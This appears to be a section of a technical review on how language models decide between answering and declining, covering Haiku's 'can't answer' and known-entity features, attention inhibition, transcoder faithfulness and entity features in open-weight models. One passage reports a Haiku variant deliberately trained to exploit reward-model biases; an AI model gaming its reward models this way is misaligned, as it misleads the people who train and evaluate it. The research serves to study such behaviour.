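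Their clearest example of attention inhibition comes from a question about bananas. Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". Two groups of heads attend from the color word back to "banana". What the researchers call concordance heads do so when the two words fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to first work out the right color and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

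The same pairs of features have opposite effects on the two groups:

| Pair of features | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow, but only in the input these heads read at the color word. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", features for numbers that differ by five raise the concordance heads' attention to the "5" and lower the discordance heads' attention to it.

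This is attention inhibition in a commercial model, and the original graphs could not have shown it. Earlier researchers also computed attributions of this kind for the name task, but they relied on manual analysis to identify which heads mattered, whereas head loadings make that choice systematic.

The method explains a head's attention score for one position at a time, so finding out why the head attends to one word can mean looking for negative terms in the scores for all the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute these terms everywhere but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs to check for a single head.

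Inactive features are a problem here too, because a feature with zero activation contributes nothing to any pair. If an inhibitor has switched off a feature that would otherwise have drawn a head's attention, the list of pairs won't show this.

Self-repair also complicates the tests. To stop Haiku from predicting "Sally", the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it.

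*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the parts of a head's query and key space that correspond to particular features, then calculates how much each part contributes to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. The unexplained remainder matters when looking for inhibition because it could contain unidentified negative terms.

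### How faithful the graphs are

A graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same output as the original by different means. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the 18-layer model by making the same change to a feature's activation in both versions and comparing the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers froze attention in both versions, so these figures don't include differences in where the heads attend.

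Errors in the size of an inhibitory effect can change whether a feature is active, because features have thresholds. In the earlier example, an inhibitory edge of −6 switches the target off. If the true effect in the original model were −3.5, the target's input would be 1.5 and it would stay on. The graph would correctly show that the effect is inhibitory but wrongly show that it switches the target off.

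A second test gave more encouraging results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Both measures ignore sign, so the test doesn't check whether the edges marked as inhibitory actually inhibit.

Changing an inhibitor and watching its direct target respond is also a weak test of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, their experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges, because they measure the same linear connection that the graph was built from. Later effects are more informative. If a graph implies that feature A suppresses feature B, and B promotes a certain word, turning A down should make that word more likely.

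Some inhibitors may also be impossible to interpret. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the graphs represent this error as error nodes. These nodes can have negative edges, but they can't be interpreted. In the graph for one disguised request to write malware, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where Haiku's refusal came from.

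Cross-layer transcoders can also merge steps that the original model performs separately. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer graph reduces them to features in the first layer, which makes it much easier to read. But in the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph hides this interaction and is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works that way.

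Critics have since shown that a cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent a network whose workings are known. They built a small network that takes four inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs in each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output, but its first-layer features produced the final answer directly, and it used no second-layer features. The real network no longer computes the answer correctly when its second-layer neuron is removed.

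Training encourages this shortcut. The penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of its output vectors, so vectors of length 3 and 4 at two layers count as 5 rather than 7. Adding an output to a feature that is already active therefore often increases the penalty less than activating a new feature later. In GPT-2 small, the critics' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for separate layers had roughly the same number in each layer. This is only indirect evidence of unfaithfulness, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small.

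The shortcut could make a graph show the wrong kind of suppression. Suppose feature A in the real model switches off feature B, which would otherwise raise a word's logit. A cross-layer transcoder might represent this as A lowering the logit directly, so the graph would show output suppression where the model uses feature inhibition. Comparing the graph with one built from separate transcoders for each layer would be a sensible check.

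Researchers could also trace the model's own neurons, without a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues expect such graphs to be useful, though they found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. He estimates from preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron, have one main function, as thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything*. Thezvi considers the work important but some of the reaction to it overblown. If the estimate holds up, researchers could look for inhibition between neurons without depending on a transcoder to be faithful to the model, though they would still have to explain attention separately.

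## Known-entity features and the default "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. They found "can't answer" features that favor declining to answer. Features for familiar people and answerable questions inhibit these features, which makes the model more willing to answer. Ameisen and colleagues used the "can't answer" features to illustrate the problem of inactive features.

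### An invented name

Pretraining rewards guessing because it teaches a language model to continue any text plausibly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without formatting it as a conversation, and Haiku continued with "pickleball". The name is invented, but a sentence that starts this way usually ends with a sport, so any sport is a reasonable guess.

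Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, discourages such guesses. When the researchers asked Haiku the question as a user would and requested a one-word answer, it apologized at some length and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

They then built an attribution graph for the first token of this reply, "I". Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", so the features that raise its logit help explain why the model declined. The graph shows two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports activate features that promote the names of sports, much as they presumably do when Haiku guesses pickleball. The other promotes the apology and is much stronger on this prompt.

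The second pathway depends on a group of "can't answer" features. In other texts, these features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or states that it has too little information. On the Batkin prompt they have two main sources of input:

- **Format features**, which are active on almost any text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate the "can't answer" features directly.
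- **Unknown-name features** activate them further. These features in turn get their input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names.

Neither source depends on information about Batkin. The format features are active whatever the user asks, and the unknown-name features seem to respond to names in general. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that "can't answer" and "unknown name" are both defaults, which apply unless something overrides them.

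### A famous name

When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when someone asks an assistant about people or things it is likely to know. Both the Jordan features and the known-answer group have negative edges to the features behind the default "can't answer" response.

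A graph leaves out features that are fully inactive, so the researchers found these edges by starting from the "can't answer" features they had seen on the Batkin prompt. On the Jordan prompt, every feature in that group was either off or less active than on the Batkin prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report each group's activation as a percentage of its highest activation on the unmodified prompts. The unknown-name and "can't answer" groups were both at 100% for Batkin and at 10% or less for Jordan. The known-answer group was at 100% for Jordan and still at 28% for Batkin, an invented name.

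Haiku also has pathways that promote "Basketball". One runs from the Jordan features to basketball, and another from the word "sport" in the question to sports in general. Inhibiting the "can't answer" response removes a competitor to these pathways, but it does not help select basketball over tennis.

### Two minus signs

An inhibitory edge to a "can't answer" feature makes an answer more likely. The feature raises the logit of the apology, so inhibiting it lowers that logit.

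A toy example shows how large this effect can be even if the answer's logit never changes. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and adds 1.5 to the logit of "I" for each unit of activation. The only alternative to "I" is the answer, the name of a sport, with a logit fixed at 3.

| | Unfamiliar name | Familiar name |
|---|---|---|
| Input from format features | +2 | +2 |
| Input from unknown-name features | +2 | 0 |
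| Input from known-answer features | 0 | −3 |
| Total input | 4 | −1 |
| Activation of "can't answer" | 4 | 0 |
| Logit of "I" | 6 | 0 |
| Logit of the sport | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of the sport | 5% | 95% |

The known-answer features lower the total in two ways here. They contribute −3 directly, and they switch off the unknown-name features, which removes another 2. Because these effects add up, moderate inhibition at each step can bring the total below the threshold.

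The known-answer features in Haiku suppress the cautious "can't answer" response, which lets the model commit to an answer. The negative heads in GPT-2 small have the opposite effect on confidence, making the model less sure of a token it was about to predict. Haiku's confidence reduction features also appear to lower confidence in this way.

### Changing the features on both prompts

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues changed one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded the model's predictions for the first token. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and promoted it by setting them to a positive multiple. The table gives the probabilities of some of the most likely first tokens.

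| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (start of a refusal) 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known-answer features at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" features at −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name features at −20× | Chess 88%, refusal 1% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known-answer features at −20× | 91% for an opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical" |
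| Jordan | "Can't answer" features at +20× | Refusal 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | Unknown-name features at +20× | Basketball 99% |

The results on the Batkin prompt fit the account well. Promoting the known-answer features, or inhibiting either default group, made Haiku invent a sport. The first change is the most informative because it tests the inhibition itself. It reduced the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups to about a third of their usual level or less, and the probability of chess rose from 0.01% to 51%. The logit gap between chess and a refusal shifted by about 11 toward chess. The change gave Haiku no information about Batkin, so Haiku hallucinated because the features that normally prevent this were suppressed.

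The results on the Jordan prompt are more mixed. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features, both default groups became more active, and one of them reached three times its level on the Batkin prompt. But Haiku did not give its usual apology. It sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", and sometimes "Playoffs", which is more of a garbled answer than an admission of ignorance.

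Promoting the "can't answer" features directly produced refusals only about half the time, and basketball still had a probability of 34% even at twenty times the reference activation. This suggests that the positive evidence for basketball is strong enough by itself to compete with the refusal pathway.

Promoting the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse. The "can't answer" group stayed at 8%, and Haiku still answered "Basketball" 99% of the time. The researchers note that stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. In the toy example, multiplying the unknown-name input by 20 would easily outweigh the −3 from the known-answer features, so a simple sum of these three inputs can't describe Haiku's behavior. Something else must suppress the "can't answer" features when the question is about Jordan, or the unknown-name features must have little effect on them there.

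### What the default depends on

The results also leave it unclear how general the default is. If the format features could activate the "can't answer" group alone, that group should stay active without the unknown-name features. But it dropped to 7% with the unknown-name features at −20×. Haiku's default might therefore be to decline questions about unfamiliar names rather than questions in general.

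Multiplying the unknown-name features by a large negative number doesn't prove that the format features can't keep the "can't answer" group active alone. A large negative multiple reverses a feature's effect instead of just removing it, as in Mazur and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats, so the unknown-name features may have pushed the group down despite its input from the format features. Setting the unknown-name features to zero would show whether the format features are enough.

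The changes in feature activations are also weaker evidence than they look, because these experiments will almost certainly confirm some of a graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the model's output as the most important evidence.

By that standard, there is good evidence that the known-answer features can suppress a refusal, but only one of the two prompts supports the claim that unknown-name features can cause one.

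### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The circuit could produce hallucinations without any intervention. If Haiku recognizes a name but can't recall the fact in question, the known-answer features might switch off the default response anyway. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a case in questions about academic papers, where models often make up answers.

The researchers first asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Haiku apologized and wrote that it could not confidently name one. The graph looks much like the one for Batkin. Its "can't answer" features get their input from format features and from two features that seem to represent unknown names. The known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were all inactive.

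Turning on the known-answer features had an effect that grew with the strength of the intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues show. (Since these features were off, the multiples must refer to their activation on some other prompt, presumably the one about Jordan.)

- At +5×, Haiku described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers in areas such as computer science, but still declined to name one.
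- At +15×, it described Batson as an American author, and made up a famous work on ethics in business called "The Batson Principle".

In the first reply, Haiku withheld a title even though activity in the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups had already fallen to 10% or less. Either a small amount of activity in these groups is enough for a cautious reply, or other features also support caution. Haiku began with a confident statement and became cautious later in the same sentence, which shows that refusing is not a single yes-or-no decision made at the first token.

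When asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku instead named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though much more weakly than for Jordan, and they had negative edges to the unknown-name and "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku recognized Karpathy's name, which activated the known-answer features even though the model did not know the answer. With the default "can't answer" response suppressed, the model was committed to naming a paper and chose a plausible one from his field. On this account, a hallucination occurs when a familiar name suppresses the default and the model then answers from general associations.

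Inhibiting the known-answer features supported the first part of this explanation. At −5×, the two default groups rose to 63% and 32% of their reference levels, and at −10× to 80% and 57%. Haiku eventually declined to answer, but it said that Karpathy had written many influential papers and asked for more context about which ones the user meant, rather than admitting ignorance. The features for a familiar researcher had evidently kept much of their influence, and the intervention had mainly changed how Haiku used them.

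### Did Haiku know the answer?

Haiku's original reply about Karpathy complicates the explanation. Haiku named the wrong paper and falsely described Karpathy as a co-author, but then corrected itself. It attributed the work mainly to Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, and offered "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write, as a paper more closely associated with him.

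So Haiku had learned a correct answer to the question. The known-answer features may have correctly signaled that an answer was available, and the error may have come from a later step that favored a much more famous paper over the right one. That would be a failure of recall, which a better detector of unfamiliar names would not have prevented. Alternatively, Haiku may have been able to retrieve the correct title only after writing the wrong one, when the names and topic were in the text to help. In that case, the features did misfire when Haiku first answered.

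A test could distinguish between these explanations by asking about researchers whose names Haiku recognizes but whose papers it can't name, however the question is phrased. If known-answer features cause hallucinations by responding to names alone, they should be about as active for these researchers as for equally famous ones whose papers Haiku can name.

The activation levels also fit the account less neatly. The known-answer group was at 28% for Batkin, about whom Haiku declined to answer, and at most 16% for Karpathy, about whom it answered. If these figures use the same scale, the group's average activity can't determine the outcome by itself. Features specific to Karpathy might do much of the inhibiting, as features specific to Jordan do in the other graph, or a few members of the known-answer group might matter much more than the rest.

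Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling the mechanism self-knowledge. Haiku has features for being able and unable to answer, and changing them can make it answer when it lacks the information or decline when it has it. But the model may only be estimating, from how familiar a name is, whether it is likely to have the answer. They see the Karpathy case as evidence of this.

Other models can have an internal signal for whether they will answer correctly that is distinct from any signal for declining. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how much a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer will be correct, beyond what the text of the question predicts. For a Llama model on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the activations added 24.9 points. The test counted refusals together with wrong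 answers, so the gain could have come from a signal for declining. With refusals excluded, the gain was still 20.8 points. Most of the signal therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones among the questions the model tried to answer. Nobody has reported a comparable measurement for Haiku's known-answer features. Such a measurement would show whether those features track more than familiarity.

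### How much of the mechanism the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report that their interventions produced interesting effects only when the changes were large relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. They take this as a sign that their circuit explains only part of the mechanism.

The Batkin experiment shows why. If the known-answer features alone explained why Haiku declines for Batkin and answers for Jordan, raising them on the Batkin prompt to their level on the Jordan prompt should produce an answer. If it takes several times that level, other components must normally contribute too. One candidate, already in the graphs, is direct inhibition from features about Jordan. Others could be in error nodes, or in attention heads that respond to familiar names, which the graphs could miss because they treat attention patterns as fixed.

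The feature labels are also uncertain. The features that Lindsey and colleagues call "unknown name" are consistently active on last names. The label is based on their place in the circuit, because the texts that activate them do not clearly separate unknown people from known ones. They could also be last-name features that other features suppress when the name is famous. Both descriptions fit the two graphs, but only the first gives reason to expect a refusal when the features are activated on the Jordan prompt, and that experiment did not produce one.

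Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, showed that labels based on example texts can also be unreliable. When a model had to name the color of grass, two features were both active on the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect on the answer. The second feature mattered for writing the color as a numerical code.

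Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored it from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for the worst; random guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 from example texts alone, which improved to 0.381 when it also had a list of the later features that each candidate connects to. The groups were hard by design, so most labels are probably more reliable than these scores suggest, but the results still show why a name like "known answer" needs support from interventions.

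Their list of connections would be less useful for the known-answer features because it relies on a co-occurrence filter, and such filters hide the most effective inhibitors.

The sample is also small, consisting mainly of four names and two kinds of question. The researchers chose these examples because the method had worked on them, and it works on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study is good evidence that Haiku can suppress a default refusal through known-answer features, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens or what share of Haiku's hallucinations start this way.

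### Other defaults in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues report seeing "default" circuits in several places, and their main examples are the "can't answer" and unknown-name features. Three other cases in the study help show what is distinctive about the entity circuit.

The closest parallel is in how Haiku chooses the language of an answer. Asked in English, French or Chinese for the opposite of "small", it uses many of the same features to arrive at the concept of largeness, and other features determine the language of the answer. Features for an opening quotation mark in English text have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large". Lindsey and colleagues found that the quotation-mark features instead inhibit features that suppress the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. The English cue therefore helps produce "large" mainly through another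 double negative.

The researchers interpret this as a sign that English is the default output language. In one experiment, they replaced the English cues with Chinese ones, and Haiku answered in Chinese. This confirms that the cues affect the output language, but it does not isolate the effect of the double inhibition, because the new cues also promoted Chinese words.

In another case, a user asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused with its usual apology. In the graph, features for the assistant's role and for refusing inhibit a group of features for warning the user. When the researchers inhibited the format features, Haiku replaced the apology with an immediate warning in capital letters not to mix the two chemicals.

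Here two cautious responses compete. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning trained the standard apology so strongly that it suppressed a more useful warning. The experiments on this prompt set features to −2 or −3 times their original activation, compared with multiples of 5 to 20 for Batkin and Jordan. These interventions are less extreme but still go well beyond removing the features.

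A feature can also be active by default without an override. The researchers studied a variant of Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Features representing those biases were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant, and they received direct input from the format features. Fine-tuning had apparently linked them to the assistant's role as a whole. The format features also activate the default in the entity circuit, but there a familiar name can cancel their effect.

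### A persona that raises "I don't know"

In a later experiment, role-play also led Haiku to say it didn't know an answer it could give. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told the model to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, 3√3, when told to act as a graduate student or given no role.

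The attribution graph runs from the words "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for role-playing as a child, which increase the activity of features for "I don't know". A feature for hard problems contributes to the same pathway. That feature is also active when Haiku plays a graduate student and answers correctly, so it isn't enough on its own to produce a refusal. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler persona does answer. When Kauvar turned it on for that question, the persona became more likely to decline.

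Kauvar describes only positive effects. Knowing the answer may normally keep Haiku's "can't answer" default off, and the persona may then raise it back above its threshold. The graph would fit this explanation, but the post doesn't report any such inhibition. The persona might equally activate "I don't know" features that were never part of the entity circuit. The team presents these monthly updates as preliminary, and this one examines a single graph.

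The vignette shows that knowing an answer is not always enough to make Haiku give it. In the entity circuit, the model declines unless evidence of knowledge suppresses the refusal. Here, Haiku withholds an answer it demonstrably knows because it was instructed to play a child. If the instruction and the knowledge act on the same features, the response depends on the balance of positive and negative inputs to those features. Measuring the known-answer features with and without the persona could test this.

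### Newer Claude models

Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of the entity circuit in any Claude model after 3.5 Haiku, though it has continued to use the methods. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the tools Anthropic tried for investigating the model's behavior.

The company's researchers have repeated another of the original study's experiments on Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit", as Haiku had. The researchers then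 changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations, which changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts.

That makes it more plausible that other mechanisms from the Haiku study exist in newer models, but planning a rhyme has little to do with declining a question. A verbal description would also be weak evidence of inhibition, because it could indicate that a model represents a name as unfamiliar but wouldn't show which features had raised or lowered that representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions sometimes contain false details about the text, so they read the descriptions for recurring themes.

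Models from different developers decline to answer at very different rates, so they may not all share Haiku's default. On PopQA, the Llama model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* refused 62.9% of questions, while the Qwen model refused 1.7%. A model that almost never declines may have no default refusal to suppress, or may suppress it nearly all the time. Refusal rates can't distinguish between these possibilities, but anyone can examine the internals of open-weight models, and *Do I Know This Entity?* found directions for known and unknown entities in such models before the Haiku study.

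## Known and unknown entities in open-weight models

Outside researchers can test the idea of a default refusal only in open-weight models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (November 2024) describes some features that are active mainly on familiar names and others that are active mainly on unfamiliar ones. It covers Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Finding the features

The researchers took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

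They then applied existing sparse autoencoders, from the collections Gemma Scope and LlamaScope, to the residual stream at the last token of each name. Every feature got a score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. For unknown-entity features, the score is the unknown fraction minus the known fraction. The researchers wanted features that work for any kind of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers.

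In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often, and the known-entity features less often, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

### Steering the chat model

To test whether the features affect refusals, the researchers added a feature's output direction to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They scaled this vector to about twice the norm of the residual stream and added it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message.

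Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could cause a hallucination. For example, the model normally declines to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, but with this direction added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

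The researchers also edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, likewise found directions linked to made-up facts about unknown entities and used them to steer a model's behavior.

*Do I Know This Entity?* uses sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, before fine-tuning taught it to decline questions. Their features can also steer refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. Recognizing a name is useful in pretraining too, because a familiar name makes the next words easier to predict. Fine-tuning may only have had to connect this recognition to refusal.

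Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a change that fits this explanation. They measured how far the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B pointed toward cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The". In the base model, questions about real entities scored 23.2 units higher on this scale than questions about invented ones, but in the fine-tuned chat model they scored 49.8 units lower.

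### A second route, through attention

The entity features also affect how Gemma 2 2B retrieves facts. Early attention heads gather information about a name at its last token, and later heads copy the requested attribute, such as a film's director, to the position where the model makes its prediction. Two of these later heads, L18H5 and L20H3, attend much more to known entities than to unknown ones.

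Raising the unknown-entity feature at the name reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when it was familiar. Raising the known-entity feature increased their attention to it. Both interventions change the residual stream at the position being attended to, so they act through the heads' keys. The unknown-entity feature therefore inhibits attention differently from the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which change the name movers' queries.

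An unfamiliar name can therefore make an answer less likely in two ways. It can favor a refusal, which competes with the answer, or it can reduce retrieval of the facts needed for the answer. The second effect doesn't depend on a refusal, since a base model that fails to retrieve a birthplace will guess a city. Unfamiliar names may also reduce retrieval in Haiku, but its attribution graphs could not have shown this because they hold attention fixed.

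It's unclear how much the model relies on these two heads. Galeone and colleagues removed all attention output from layer 17 onward in Gemma 2 2B, including the output of both heads. The model still answered 95% of questions about real entities correctly, down from 100%, while refusals on invented entities rose from 60% to 75%. This is consistent with weaker retrieval leading to more refusals, but the questions were few and easy, and the intervention removed many other heads too.

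### The entity signal in other models

Later studies have confirmed that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 entities that the original researchers had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the known-entity feature scored 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) found a feature that scored 0.81 in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model from a different developer. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.89, so detecting the difference doesn't require a special feature.

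Galeone and colleagues report a perfect score for distinguishing real from invented names in Gemma 2 2B from layer 5 onward. The task is made easier by the spelling of many invented names, such as "Norlandia", which gives them away. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (0.99), so the model seems to track more than spelling.

A signal for familiarity will still miss many errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. After training on 1,000 examples of the second kind, models declined only 28% of questions that led to the first kind. Training on the first kind raised this to only 33%. Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers looks like the first kind, since the name was familiar and the answer came from the right field.

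Other features may help with such cases. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports one in the earlier model Gemma 2B that is associated with undisclosed or unknown information. When the model attempted an answer, this feature separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

### Natural activations have much weaker effects

Models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so steering with a perpendicular vector twice as long as the stream shrinks everything else the next layer reads to about 45% of its usual size. The model may then decline to answer for reasons that don't affect its normal behavior.

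Che and Li tested this on the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Steering again worked, raising refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the much higher value produced by steering raised them by 12 points. Since the full steering effect was 46 points, much of it probably came from steering the tokens after the name.

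The known-entity feature did no better in a test of accuracy. Gemma answers more accurately when a question about a video game uses the full title "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

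Che and Li then swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. They did this for the two features and for a direction in each model, calculated from the difference between average activations on known and unknown entities. Gemma declined questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often than questions about known ones, and Llama 3.1 8B declined them 44.8 points more often. The table shows how much of each gap appeared when a known entity was given an unknown entity's value, and how much disappeared in the reverse swap.

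| What the researchers exchanged | Share of gap created on known entities | Share of gap removed on unknown entities |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the single features has an effect distinguishable from zero. The published features evidently track familiarity, but at their natural values they account for little of its influence on refusals, at least at that token.

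In Llama, by contrast, giving a known entity an unknown entity's value along the direction made the model decline almost as often as it does for unknown entities. This is the best evidence from an open-weight model that a natural level of unfamiliarity can cause a refusal. Giving an unknown entity a known entity's value hardly reduced refusals. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information and keep the refusal in place when one position is changed, much as backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for missing name movers.

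Redundancy could also reconcile these results with the sharp fall in refusals after the weight edit, which blocked the unknown-entity direction at every layer and token. Che and Li found a similar contrast with a separate direction that controls whether a model refuses instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

### Whether declining is the default

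Open-weight models vary too much for Haiku's default refusal to be a general rule.

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B answers most questions about entities it doesn't know. In Che and Li's test it declined only a third of them without steering, and Galeone and colleagues found that it made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented entities. If Gemma has a default refusal, an unfamiliar name is usually not enough to keep it active.

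Qwen3-1.7B seems to have the opposite default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested it on 296 questions about events before its training data ended. The model declined none of them and got 156 wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, and they nearly always opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". A recent date, rather than an unfamiliar name, appears to trigger its refusals.

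The same study found a feature in Qwen that promotes this opening but no comparable feature for made-up answers, so making up an answer seems to be Qwen's default. The search was limited, though, because the sparse autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations. Increasing the feature's activation made the model start all 30 test replies with a refusal phrase, but it declined to answer in only about a third of them. Forcing the model to begin with the same phrase, without changing any feature, led it to decline at about the same rate.

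Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. The paper groups it with Gemma and Haiku as a model that declines by default. This is plausible for Llama, but its high refusal rate could also mean that unfamiliar questions actively trigger refusals. For Gemma, the classification is hard to reconcile with how often the model answers.

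Training probably explains much of the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent step, although Gemma 2's developers did include some examples of refusals to reduce hallucinations. The split also appears in larger models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognize people's names and found that one group of models often declined, while another always wrote a confident biography.

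### A rival account: abstention as a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, propose that models first build up a tendency to answer, and that components favoring abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse it. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The unanswerable questions they used either had no definitive answer or came with texts that lacked the needed information.

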